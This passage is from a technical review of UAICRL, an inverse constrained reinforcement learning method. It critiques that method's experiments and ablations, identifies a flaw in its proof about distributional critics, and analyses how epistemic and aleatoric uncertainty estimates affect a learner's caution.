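- **Ant**, a four-legged robot, broke the constraint in 42% of trajectories under UAICRL, more than under three of the four rivals. These differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. UAICRL did earn the most reward, at 1,314 against 965 for the next best method.
- **Walker**, another two-legged robot, never broke the constraint under any method, so only the reward can separate them. UAICRL earned 400 and the next best method 222. An episode ends when the robot falls over, and many robots may have fallen before they could reach the forbidden region.
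- **Swimmer** broke the constraint in 86% of trajectories under UAICRL and in 88% to 92% under the rivals. It moves most easily towards the forbidden region, and Xu and Liu note that even an agent with the true constraint struggled. By the same calculation as for Half-Cheetah, noise alone would carry a motionless swimmer over the limit in about 80% of episodes.
- **Pendulum**, which balances a pole on a cart, improved from 87% under the best rival to 52%. But its episodes were very short.

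In Pendulum, every permitted step earns at least 0.1, and UAICRL earned only 0.26 on average before the first violation or the end of the episode, which means it averaged fewer than three permitted steps out of a possible 100. The competing methods earned between 0.06 and 0.16. The limit is only 0.015 to the left of the centre, so one step of noise from the centre would cross it with a probability of about 44%. A lower violation rate here might mean that the learner stayed further to the right, or that the pole fell before the cart drifted over the limit.

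In the motorway task, the car must stay below 40 metres per second among traffic that follows recorded human driving, and noise disturbs the agent's actions. UAICRL achieved the highest reward with a low violation rate. The reward-penalty method had fewer violations, but it produced driving too cautious to get much reward. When Xu and Liu added a second constraint, on the distance to other cars, rewards fell considerably and violation rates stayed about the same. UAICRL still performed best. The task comes from the benchmark of Liu, Luo and colleagues, who generate demonstrations with trained agents because nobody knows exactly which limits human drivers observe. So this experiment, too, probably shows little about how well UAICRL would reproduce human caution.

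### Removing one half at a time

Xu and Liu tested each half of UAICRL separately by training one version without the CVaR constraint and another without the generated trajectories. On the robots, both versions generally did better than the four competing methods, which suggests that each half is useful without the other. They present the comparison as training curves without final figures, so it gives only a rough idea of how much each half adds.

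Removing the generated trajectories made the most difference on Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker, whose states consist of 18, 113 and 18 numbers. It made less difference on Swimmer and Pendulum, whose states consist of 10 and 4. Xu and Liu explain that a fixed set of demonstrations covers less of a larger space, which leaves more gaps for the generated trajectories to fill. We would expect this pattern if the trajectories reduced epistemic uncertainty. However, the noise on Swimmer and Pendulum may have been too large for a better constraint to help much. A more direct test would vary the number of demonstrations for one robot. If the generated trajectories make up for missing evidence, they should help less as the learner gets more real demonstrations.

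For the other half, there is a cleaner test. Xu and Liu gave the learner the true constraint, so that inference played no part, and compared three ways of training the policy:

1. a standard method that limits the mean cost;
2. UAICRL's distributional critic with a limit on the mean cost;
3. the same critic with a limit on CVaR at α = 0.25.

In most tasks, the third learner violated the constraint less often than the second, although it sometimes became too cautious and gave up reward. Because the two learners differ only in the risk measure, this comparison is the best evidence that the CVaR constraint itself reduces violations. At a critical cell on one grid, the standard method moved left, close to the forbidden cells, while the learner with the distributional critic moved diagonally and stayed farther from them. The critic also predicted higher and more variable costs for riskier moves,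 as it should.

### How risk-averse was the learner?

The test with the true constraint used α = 0.25, but the main experiments used that value only for Half-Cheetah and Pendulum. Ant, Walker and Swimmer used 0.95, which is barely risk-averse. Violations fell substantially only on Half-Cheetah and Pendulum. This is consistent with the CVaR constraint helping, but five tasks are too few to establish that, and Walker had no violations to prevent.

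Reward on the Walker robot kept rising during training for the two versions with the CVaR constraint, while it levelled off or fell for the other methods. Xu and Liu suggest that the constraint taught the robot to keep a safe distance from danger, but at α = 0.95 the learner had hardly more reason to do so than one that limits the mean. Reward may instead have kept rising because predicting a whole distribution made the critic easier to train, or because of some other difference between the versions.

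The paper's equations, and its use of "averse" for α = 0.25, support reading α as the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages. Some authors count α from the other end, so that 0.95 refers to the worst 5%. If the code followed that convention, the evidence would count against the CVaR constraint. Ant, Walker and Swimmer would have had a strongly risk-averse learner and no clear reduction in violations, while Half-Cheetah and Pendulum would have had a limit on the average of the worst 75% of outcomes, which is at most a third above the overall mean. The README that Jasonxu1225 published with the official code doesn't list the risk levels. It mentions separate configuration files for different noise levels, so α could also vary with the noise, although the paper gives only one value per robot.

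### More noise and fewer violations

Xu and Liu found that more noise did not always worsen results. They argue that the critic has trouble detecting very small noise, while larger noise noticeably widens the predicted cost distribution and so makes the learner more cautious.

This explanation requires a distributional critic, but Liu, Luo and colleagues had already seen the same effect without one. In their robot tests, a moderate amount of noise led the single-estimate method and the classifier to infer stricter constraints and commit fewer violations. In the grid tests, raising the rate of random actions from 0.001 to 0.01 also lowered the violation rate in six of the fifteen combinations of grid and method, five of which used methods with no distributional critic. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Another possibility is that noise spreads the learner's own trajectories over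 more states, so the constraint update raises the cost of a wider area. The learner would then look cautious, but it would violate the constraint less often because it had mistakenly inferred too strict a rule.

### Limiting the tail when the constraint is known

Even when the learner is told the cost of every step, a limit on CVaR does not reliably prevent rare bad outcomes. In the experiments of Tetteh and Fleming, it prevented them on several simulated robots but not in navigation, where standard methods had also left the tail far over budget. All but one of those standard navigation policies exceeded the budget of 25 even on average. The exception had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139.

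They tried four ways of strengthening the constraint on maps crowded with hazards:

- restricting the policy where a critic predicts danger;
- telling the agent how much of its budget remains;
- raising the penalty after costly episodes;
- using a critic with 32 quantiles and a CVaR penalty.

None of the 17 settings evaluated on the simpler map, including the CVaR critic, which resembles UAICRL's, brought the worst tenth within the budget. Even under heavy penalties, the worst tenth had a cost above about 130.

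Replacing CVaR with the mean made little difference to safety on the two robots where this was tested. On Half-Cheetah, which had a speed limit in these tests, the CVaR version earned 2,868 and the mean version 2,948, both with no cost even in the worst tenth of episodes, although the mean version trained for twice as long. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, both versions trained for the same length of time, and the mean version earned more on average. In a test with one seed, a standard method also had a safe tail on both robots when Tetteh and Fleming trained it with a lower limit on the mean. UAICRL's budget is almost zero, so limiting only the mean already pushes the learner strongly to avoid every cost, and CVaR may add little.

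Tetteh and Fleming explain their results by how often episodes were both safe and rewarding, which varied widely between tasks. All 200 test episodes of their main method were safe on Half-Cheetah, while safe, rewarding episodes made up only 7% on one navigation task. In a single-seed test on a navigation map with one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 to 177. Even the map with one hazard was over budget. However, all their successes were in locomotion and all their failures in navigation, so other differences between the two kinds of task could be responsible. Their tests also ran deterministic policies on a new map in each episode, so much of the variation in cost may come from the maps, whereas in UAICRL's experiments the noise disturbs every step.

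### Varying evidence and noise independently

UAICRL's main claim is that one component deals with missing knowledge and the other with chance. To test this, we would have to vary the amounts of evidence and noise independently and check whether each estimate responds only to its own cause. No reported test of ICRL does this. Xu and Liu changed the noise but kept the number of demonstrations fixed for each robot.

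Other studies have varied the number of demonstrations. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), the error in the constraints inferred for a partner robot fell from 0.190 with one demonstration to 0.009 with eight, in a task with two mobile robot arms. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024), the mean squared error for Half-Cheetah fell from 0.13 with 50 demonstrations to 0.017 with 200. The closest precedent is *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023), which varied the number of demonstrations with and without observation noise and found that more demonstrations improved accuracy in both cases. But these studies measure the accuracy of the inferred constraints, and a learner can infer an accurate constraint without correctly estimating its uncertainty.

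*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable template. It reports two experiments on classifiers, one that changes the size of the training set and one that replaces a growing share of the labels at random. The paper requires each uncertainty estimate to rise with its own cause and to stay the same when only the other cause changes. The second requirement is needed because total uncertainty rises with both causes, so it would meet the first as an estimate of either kind of uncertainty without separating the two.

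For constraint inference, the test could use a small grid and work as follows:

1. Choose ten cells, including X, that may or may not be forbidden. This gives 1,024 possible rules, few enough to calculate the exact posterior.
2. Record sets of 5, 20, 80 and 320 expert trips, all on the same floor.
3. Train the learner on each set with slip rates of 0%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and repeat all 16 combinations with ten fresh sets of trips.
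4. After training, measure how much the members of the constraint network disagree about X, and how widely the predicted cost varies for a fixed walk beside X.

If the two estimates are separate, the results should follow this pattern:

| Change | Disagreement about X | Spread of cost on the walk |
|---|---|---|
| More trips, same slip rate | Falls | Stays the same |
| Higher slip rate, same trips | Stays the same | Rises |

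The demonstrations have to stay the same when the learner's slip rate changes, because an expert on a slippery floor would keep further from X and the new trips would contain different evidence about the rule. The walk also has to stay the same, because a learner that becomes more certain about X may stop going near it, which would reduce the spread of its costs even though the floor was just as slippery. The exact posterior is a reference throughout. It also provides a check on cells like Y that have no bearing on any recorded trip, since disagreement about those cells should not fall however many trips the learner is given.

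UAICRL may fail parts of this test for two reasons. Its measure of disagreement relies on dropout, and *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) notes that uncertainty estimates from dropout provably do not concentrate as data accumulate, so the disagreement about X might stay high after 320 trips. The spread of costs might also change when it shouldn't. If φ at X falls from 0.5 to 0 as the evidence comes in, the learned cost of a slip into X rises from 0.5 to 1, which doubles the spread due to those slips even if the slip rate stays the same. Running the critic again with the true cost would show how much of the change in spread comes from the change in learned cost.

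The same design could test behaviour by training four versions of UAICRL: the full method, one without the CVaR constraint, one without the generated trajectories, and one without either. If Xu and Liu are right about what each part does, the CVaR constraint should help most when slips are common, and the generated trajectories when demonstrations are few. If each part helped about equally in all conditions, both would more likely be general improvements to training. On a robot, three numbers of demonstrations, three noise levels, four versions and four seeds would require 144 runs. Xu and Liu report two to four hours per run on their hardware, so doing the runs one at a time would take 12 to 24 days.

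## Do the two estimates measure different things?

Nobody has run the full test on an ICRL method. Researchers have run versions of it on classifiers, where common methods usually fail at least part of it. UAICRL avoids one cause of failure by using separate networks to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but both estimates have other problems.

### What mutual information measures

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) criticises the usual way of splitting entropy, which takes mutual information as epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy of the members as aleatoric. If a learner has no idea how likely an outcome is, so that every probability from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits count as aleatoric. If the learner then rules out every probability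 except 0 and 1, and finds those two equally plausible, the mutual information rises to the full 1 bit, even though the learner has narrowed the possibilities. The paper concludes that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

Kirchhof and colleagues use the same two-point belief to show how much researchers' definitions differ. The belief has the most epistemic uncertainty possible if the term means disagreement between plausible models, and almost none if it means the number of plausible models. A third definition uses the distance from the training data, so the belief alone doesn't determine how much epistemic uncertainty there is.

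This objection is much weaker for a yes-or-no constraint, because complete ignorance about X means an even split between 0 and 1, and 1 bit is the correct value for that split. The objection still applies to variational ICRL, whose Beta(1,1) is the uniform belief with 0.28 bits.

Some researchers measure variance instead, as in the split of Var(*y*) in the section on posteriors. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, use variance because they consider it free of the problems that Wimmer and colleagues found. It fixes one of them. A uniform belief between 0.3 and 0.7 has a mutual information of about 0.04 bits and an equally wide one between 0 and 0.4 has about 0.07, but both have the same variance. Variance doesn't fix the problem above, since it is 1/12 for the uniform belief between 0 and 1 and 1/4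 for the two-point belief.

The aleatoric half of the entropy split has a more serious problem for constraint inference. Suppose the learner doesn't know how often steps slip and considers every slip rate equally plausible. The average entropy over those rates is 0.72 bits, so the learner estimates a lot of randomness even though the floor may be dry. If it then finds that steps never slip, the estimate falls to zero, although the floor hasn't changed. The aleatoric estimate is a guess based on limited knowledge, so it should change as evidence comes in. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes the entropy split as a convention of modelling rather than a property of the data.

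### Tests on classifiers

Wimmer and colleagues tested how the two estimates change in image classifiers. They used two methods, ensembles of ten networks and sampling from an approximate posterior around a single network, and trained on between 1% and 100% of two image datasets. The aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew in three of the four combinations of method and dataset. They also reduced the image resolution, in the extreme case to about 3 by 3 pixels. The aleatoric estimate rose, as it should, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low even where accuracy collapsed.

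De Jong and colleagues, whose two experiments were the template for the ICRL test in the previous section, provide more systematic numbers. They applied four ways of producing members to images, wine measurements and brain signals, and compared the entropy split with a variance split. In the variance split, each member predicts a mean and a variance for every class score. The predicted variance represents chance, and the spread of the means across members represents missing knowledge.

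Their score averages four errors. Two measure how far each estimate's correlation with its own cause falls short of 1, and the other two measure how strongly each estimate correlates with the wrong cause. A perfect method scores 0. A method that reported the total uncertainty twice, and tracked both causes perfectly, would score 0.5. These are the averages over the four datasets:

| How the members arise | Entropy split | Variance-based split |
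|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Random removal of connections | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Random changes to the weights | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Separately trained ensemble | 0.43 | 0.59 |

None of the variance-based splits beats 0.5. Dropout with the entropy split, which is how UAICRL estimates mutual information, is only slightly better than 0.5 on average. It did much better on the image dataset CIFAR-10 (0.30) than on the brain signals (0.61), where data were scarce and noisy, as demonstrations often are.

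On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the error was mostly in the aleatoric estimate. When a separately trained ensemble was used with the entropy split, the epistemic estimate hardly responded to label noise (a correlation of 0.015), but the aleatoric estimate responded strongly to the amount of training data (0.947). We would expect this if the aleatoric estimate is a guess about chance that depends on what the learner knows.

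The direction of the error also varies, so there is no standard correction. In De Jong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the aleatoric estimate rose with more data when they trained networks from scratch and fell when they started from a network already trained on other images. These results are also averages over whole datasets, so even a good score would not show that the split works for a single input, such as one walk beside X.

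### Correlated estimates can both be right

Kirchhof and colleagues go further and conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be exactly separated. Their main empirical evidence is a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which the two estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 across many methods. (A rank correlation of 1 means that both estimates put the inputs in the same order.) Aleatoric and epistemic estimates were also about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting where human annotators disagree.

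However, highly correlated estimates can still be accurate. De Jong and colleagues point out that if the true uncertainties rise and fall together, accurate estimates must too. This could easily happen on our grid. An expert who avoids slippery floor leaves few demonstrations there, so epistemic uncertainty is greatest in the same cells as aleatoric uncertainty.

We need to know the true values to tell how much correlation is excessive. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outputs from a known prior with known noise. They could then compute the correct posterior and compare 17 methods with it. Mucsányi, who led the earlier benchmark, is a co-author.

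The true posterior variance and the true noise had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.50 for dropout and 0.36 for a separately trained ensemble, so neither was far from the true value. For the worst method, a type of boosted decision tree, it was 1.00. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the problem is less severe than the earlier benchmark suggested, at least when posterior variance is the target.

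But estimates can have the right correlation with each other and still be inaccurate. The methods' epistemic estimates had rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.69 with the correct values, which here include the model's prediction error as well as the posterior variance. The correlations for the aleatoric estimates ranged from 0.42 to 0.86. All the tasks involved predicting a number, so the results may not carry over to a yes-or-no constraint.

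Wizgall and colleagues also give a reason to discount the evidence from unfamiliar inputs. They trained models on white wines and used the epistemic estimate to pick out red wines. The methods' ranking on this task closely matched their ranking by accuracy in the main test. When they compared only red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, the ranking changed, and two of the most accurate methods did little better than guessing. Success at detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on how the inputs differ from the training data, so it is a poor measure of whether an estimate is correct.

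One way to separate the two estimates is to train them on different targets. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives them separate parameters and trains the epistemic estimate to predict the model's errors and the aleatoric estimate to predict lasting ambiguity in the labels. This substantially reduced the correlation between them on five benchmarks without hurting accuracy. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that the aleatoric estimate tracked human disagreement only where the dataset recorded it.

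An ICRL learner usually has no such record. Several trips by the same expert from the same starting point could serve a similar purpose by showing how much the expert's behaviour varies in the same situation. They would not show how the rule applies in places the expert never goes.

### When disagreement doesn't depend on evidence

Even a measure that separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in principle works only if disagreement between ensemble members reflects missing knowledge. Jain and Bates (2025) offer some evidence that it can in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They retrain a classifier many times on randomly reweighted copies of its data and compute the mutual information between the retrained classifiers. They prove that the ratio of this estimate to the true mutual information approaches 1 as the dataset grows. In their experiments, most of the estimate came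 from the random seeds used in training, which may be why ordinary ensembles work as well as they do.

The proof assumes that the model can represent the truth and that the data eventually identify it. Young studies cases where the data do not identify it. In a version of the hidden-bit example from the first section, the true epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.368 nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). The disagreement between eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end, because all eight had learned the same hedged prediction. That was the best single prediction available, but the extra training had provided no information about the hidden bit.

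That result applies when training leads every member to one best answer. Young proves that, in linear models where many answers fit the data equally well, the members' disagreement depends on the size of their random starting weights. Doubling that size quadruples the variance between members, even if the data stay the same.

Cell Y, which lies on neither route, has the same problem. The demonstrations contain no information about Y, so an ensemble of constraint networks could disagree about it a lot or a little depending on how they were trained. Jain and Bates's result is more relevant to cells such as X, where more trips help identify the rule.

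### The proof that the critic captures chance

UAICRL does not obtain both estimates from a single split. Its estimate of chance is the spread of the cost critic's predictions, and Xu and Liu offer a proof, their Proposition 1, that this spread captures aleatoric uncertainty. The proof starts from

$$Z=\bar C+\gamma P Z$$

Here *Z* lists the random future costs from each state, *C̄* lists the immediate costs averaged over the policy's actions, and *P* contains the transition probabilities. The distributional Bellman equation given earlier uses the future cost from *one* random next state. The product *PZ* instead averages the future costs of all possible next states, which removes the randomness of the transition.

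Suppose a state has no cost of its own and is followed with equal probability by a state with a future cost of 0 or a state with a future cost of 1. Ignoring discounting, the first state's future cost has a variance of 0.25. The proof's equation averages the two outcomes, giving ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 every time, so the variance becomes 0 and the equation omits the variation that the critic is supposed to capture.

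The resulting formula for entropy doesn't measure randomness in the transitions either. It simplifies to

$$H(Z)=H(\bar C)-\log\left|\det(I-\gamma P)\right|$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. Only the second term depends on the transitions. With two states and γ = 0.9, it takes these values:

| Transitions | Random? | Second term, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay in the same state | No | 4.61 |
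| Move to either state with probability ½ | Yes | 2.30 |
| Always switch to the other state | No | 1.66 |

The random case lies between two cases with no randomness. The first term doesn't help, because UAICRL's learned cost is a fixed number for each state and action. *C̄* is therefore not random, and its entropy under the continuous definition used in the proof is minus infinity for any transitions.

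The equation is correct for a different quantity, the *expected* future cost. Suppose the learner is unsure of the cost function, so that *C̄* is random because of missing knowledge. The expected future cost under each possible cost function satisfies the equation, and *H*(*Z*) describes the learner's uncertainty about that expectation. The formula therefore makes more sense as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

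The error removes the theoretical support for the claim but doesn't affect the critic, because the algorithm doesn't rely on this equation. The critic learns from one sampled next state at a time, and the update equation in the paper's main text correctly mixes the distributions of the next states. In the example, a critic trained this way would put half its quantiles at 0 and half at 1. In Xu and Liu's grid tests, riskier moves had more variable predicted costs, which also supports the critic.

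The critic's prediction for a state includes the randomness of the policy as well as chance in the world. If one action always has a cost of 0, another always has a cost of 1, and the policy chooses between them with equal probability, the critic predicts a variance of 0.25 even in a world with no chance events. That variance disappears if training makes the policy choose the first action every time. We could exclude the policy's randomness by having the critic predict costs for a given sequence of actions.

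### The entropy term

UAICRL's other estimate is mutual information, which Xu and Liu aimed to reduce. Their training objective keeps only each member's entropy and rewards higher entropy on unfamiliar trajectories.

Suppose two members give such a trajectory probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 of being feasible. If training moves both members to 0.5, the mutual information falls from about 0.49 nats to zero:

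| Members' predictions | Total | Counted as chance | Counted as missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The objective has moved uncertainty from one estimate to the other without giving the learner new evidence or changing its overall prediction.

Xu and Liu leave out one term, the entropy of the average prediction. They describe it as independent of the network's parameters, but they estimate it by averaging the members' predictions, which depend on those parameters. With this term included, members that agree would score equally well at 0.05, 0.5 or 0.95, but without it the objective favours 0.5. Two members that both predict 0.05 already have zero mutual information, and the objective still rewards them for moving towards 0.5.

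Xu and Liu could reply that the term makes the network less overconfident, which is useful in itself. The network should not assign a probability of 95% to a prediction about a trajectory unlike any in its training data. The likelihood terms still keep the predictions close to the data where there are data, and the generated trajectories are meant to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Since policy training uses only one cost for each state and action, the policy may be the same whether a prediction of 0.5 comes from members that agree or from members that disagree.

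This is a reasonable defence of the term as a way to improve the learned constraint, but the mutual information is still unreliable as a measurement. A low value after training may mean that the learner has enough evidence, or only that the entropy term has lowered it. In the second case, anyone who used the value to decide which demonstrations to request would be misled. A simple check would be to train the network with and without the term on the same demonstrations. If the mutual information at cells such as Y falls only when the term is present, the fall is due to the term rather than to evidence.

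The pseudocode also leaves unclear how strong the effect is in practice, because the constraint update receives only the recorded and generated trajectories, with no separate set of unfamiliar ones. If the entropy term applies to these two sets, it acts as a general penalty on confidence, and its effect on cells far from the data would depend on how the network generalises.

### Doubt as a fixed cost

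The learned cost connects the two parts of UAICRL. Suppose a region is either entirely forbidden or entirely permitted, and the learner assigns a 10% chance that it is forbidden. The feasibility φ is then 0.9 throughout the region, so each step has a learned cost of 0.1. Over ten steps, ignoring discounting, the critic predicts a total cost of exactly 1. But if each forbidden step really costs 1, the true total is either 10, with a probability of 10%, or 0, with a probability of 90%.

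Drawing a random cost at each step would not solve this. If the simulator charged 1 with a probability of 10% on each step, independently of the others, the high and low draws would partly cancel out. The region is forbidden on all ten steps or on none, so the learner needs a single draw for the whole region:

| How doubt enters | Possible totals | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of 0.1 at each step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
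| Separate draw at each step | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| One draw for the whole region | 0 or 10 | 1 | 9 |

A good reply to this objection is that the critic is supposed to measure chance, and doubt about the rule isn't chance. A method that separates the two should therefore keep that doubt out of the critic's spread. On this view, the variance of 9 belongs in the epistemic estimate. The mean is also correct in all three rows, which is enough for a learner that limits only the mean cost.

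UAICRL does not estimate epistemic uncertainty in the accumulated cost. Its mutual information concerns whether a trajectory is feasible, and neither the critic nor the policy uses it. The policy does use CVaR, but CVaR treats the region where the constraint is in doubt as if its cost were known to be 1.

Uncertainty about the rule also distorts the estimate of the variance that comes from chance. Suppose a walk ends in X 20% of the time, X has a cost of 1 if it is forbidden, and the learner assigns a 10% probability to X being forbidden. The variance due to slips is 0.16 if X is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted, so on average it is 0.016. But the critic receives a cost of 0.1 on 20% of walks, which has a variance of 0.0016, so the estimate is ten times too small.

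### An ensemble of quantile critics

An ensemble of quantile critics gives both kinds of uncertainty in the same units. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a single distributional critic gives no natural way to separate the two. They use an ensemble to decide which past experiences a learner should train on again. Large prediction errors are a poor guide to which experiences will teach the learner something, because some come from pure noise. Their method outperformed standard alternatives on a set of 57 video games.

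Let *z_{q,m}* be critic *m*'s estimate of the quantile at level *q*. The variance over all the estimates splits into two parts, using a formula from earlier work by Clements and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{q,m}[z_{q,m}]=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_q\big[\mathbb{E}_m[z_{q,m}]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{Var}_m[z_{q,m}]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric estimate averages each quantile over the critics, then measures the spread of those averages. The epistemic estimate measures how much each quantile varies across the critics, then averages that variation over the quantiles.

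If one critic predicts cost quantiles of 0 and 2 and another predicts 4 and 6, the averaged quantiles are 2 and 4. Their variance, 1, is the aleatoric estimate. The lower quantiles (0 and 4) and the upper quantiles (2 and 6) each have a variance of 4 between critics, so the epistemic estimate is 4. If the first critic instead predicts 0 and 6 and the second predicts 2 and 4, the averaged quantiles are 1 and 5, which gives an aleatoric estimate of 4. The variance between critics is then 1 for each quantile, so the epistemic estimate is 1. The total variance is 5 in both cases because the four numbers are the same.

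Charpentier and colleagues use a different split, which takes the average spread within each member as aleatoric and the spread between the members' means as epistemic. The two splits agree on the first pair of critics but not on the second:

| Critics' predictions | Quantile split: aleatoric, epistemic | Split by critic, in variances: aleatoric, epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 2} and {4, 6} | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
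| {0, 6} and {2, 4} | 4, 1 | 5, 0 |

If aleatoric uncertainty is what remains once the model is known, then 5 is the better estimate of it for the second pair. The remaining variance would be 9 if the first critic is right and 1 if the second is right, which averages to 5. But the critics disagree about whether a cost of 6 is possible, and an epistemic uncertainty of 0 does not reflect this. The quantile split captures the disagreement, which matters if the learner's objective depends on the tail of the cost distribution.

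Neither split detects an error that all the critics share. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues therefore add the distance between the ensemble's predictions and the training target to their epistemic estimate. In constraint inference, the target depends on the learned cost, so adding this distance can't reveal a wrong constraint.

### One sampled constraint for each critic

Adding more critics to UAICRL would not be enough by itself. If every critic learned from the same cost 1 − φ, they would all predict a total of 1 for the doubtful region, so the epistemic part would be zero. Any remaining disagreement would come from differences in training and would shrink as training continued, much as in Young's experiment.

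The result changes if each critic learns from a different constraint, sampled from the posterior. Suppose there are ten critics, and only one is given a constraint that forbids the region. That critic predicts a cost of 10 for every quantile, and the other nine predict 0. The average for each quantile is 1 and the variance between critics is 9, so the formula gives 9 for missing knowledge and 0 for chance. This matches the last row of the earlier table. Further training doesn't remove the disagreement, because the correct prediction depends on which constraint a critic was given. Young similarly says that an ensemble whose members were sampled from the true posterior would give the right amount of epistemic uncertainty.

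Now suppose that X is equally likely to be forbidden or permitted, and that a walk ends there 20% of the time. With five quantiles, a critic whose constraint forbids X predicts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and a critic whose constraint permits X predicts 0 throughout. The split by critic gives an aleatoric part of 0.08, the average of 0.16 and 0, and an epistemic part of 0.01. The quantile split gives an aleatoric part of 0.04 and an epistemic part of 0.05, because it counts the critics' disagreement about the worst outcome as epistemic. Once the learner finds out whether X is forbidden, the epistemic part is zero under both splits, and the aleatoric part is 0.16 if X is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted.

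Three details of the training would matter:

- **The sample must stay fixed.** Each critic needs one constraint for all cells and all of its training. If the constraint changed at every step, the critic would learn the middle row of the earlier table.
- **Ten critics may be too few.** If the region is forbidden in 10% of sampled constraints, there is a 35% chance that none of ten critics receives such a constraint. With 30 critics, the chance is about 4%.
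- **All critics must evaluate the same policy.** Otherwise, some of their disagreement would come from differences in behaviour.

Bayesian ICRL already produces suitable samples, but only for small problems. In UAICRL, each critic could instead use the constraint network with one fixed dropout mask. This would make the entropy term a bigger problem, because it would give the critics similar intermediate costs where their constraints should differ most. Dropout would also have to produce a realistic spread of constraints, and De Jong and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that.

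Some disagreement would still come from imperfect training of the critics. To measure it, we could train several critics on the *same* sampled constraint and compute the variance between them. Only disagreement beyond that level would indicate uncertainty about the constraint.

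## How caution goes wrong when one kind is taken for the other

Two routes to the goal can look equally risky for different reasons. On the slippery route, the traveller passes beside a cell that is certainly forbidden and slips into it on 10% of trips. On the doubtful route, the floor is dry, but the traveller must cross a cell that has a 10% chance of being forbidden. A single trip on either route has a 10% chance of a violation, so any measure that depends only on those odds, including CVaR, gives the two routes the same score.

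Over 100 trips, the two risks produce different spreads in the number of violations. Slips are independent, so their total usually stays close to its average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. The doubtful cell is forbidden on every trip or on none, so crossing it each time produces either 100 violations or 0.

| Violations in 100 trips | Slippery route | Doubtful route |
|---|---|---|
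| Average | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 30 |
| Average of the worst 10% of cases | 15.5 | 100 |
| Chance of none at all | 0.003% | 90% |

One answer from the expert settles the doubtful case. If the cell is permitted, the learner can cross it freely, and if not, the learner can go around it. Asking the same question about the slippery route is useless, because the learner already knows that the cell is forbidden and will keep slipping into it at the same rate.

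The question matters more in constraint inference than in ordinary reinforcement learning because an ICRL learner never observes the true cost. It could cross a forbidden cell on all 100 trips without finding out that the cell is forbidden. If a sensor reported each violation, the learner would effectively know after the first trip.

### Ignorance taken for chance

Suppose a violation is as bad as 100 extra steps and a safe detour is available. A trip on either route then has an average penalty of 10 steps. A learner that treats both risks as chance compares this penalty with the number of steps the route saves over the detour.

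If each route saves 5 steps, the learner rejects both. This is correct for the slippery route, but the learner also gives up permanently on a doubtful route that is 90% likely to be fine. If each route saves 15 steps, the learner accepts both. That is correct for the slippery route too, but on the doubtful route the learner is now running a 10% risk of 100 violations that one question would have prevented. The table gives the average number of steps gained over 100 trips on the doubtful route, compared with always taking the detour:

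| Steps saved per trip | Without asking | After asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| 10 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 15 | 500 | 1,350 | 850 |

The answer is worth most when the route saves exactly 10 steps. At that point, a learner that only weighs the risk would be indifferent between taking it and avoiding it. UAICRL can make either error because it turns doubt about the rule into a fixed penalty.

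### Chance taken for ignorance

The opposite mistake can keep a learner collecting data forever. Suppose it gathers evidence wherever the outcome of the next trip is hardest to predict. The outcome's variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on both routes. One answer reduces the variance to zero on the doubtful route, but the variance stays at 0.09 on the slippery route, so the learner keeps returning to it.

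Those trips do let the learner estimate how often it slips. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.03 after 100 trips and 0.003 after 10,000. A learner that used the standard error to decide where to collect data would eventually stop making these trips.

Using the standard error as a safety margin against slips would be a mistake. Suppose the learner is allowed 12 violations per 100 trips, and plans for its estimated slip rate of 10% plus two standard errors. After 100 trips it plans for a rate of 16% and avoids the route. After 10,000 trips it plans for 10.6% and accepts the route, although the floor is as slippery as before. It will then exceed its limit in about one in five runs of 100 trips.

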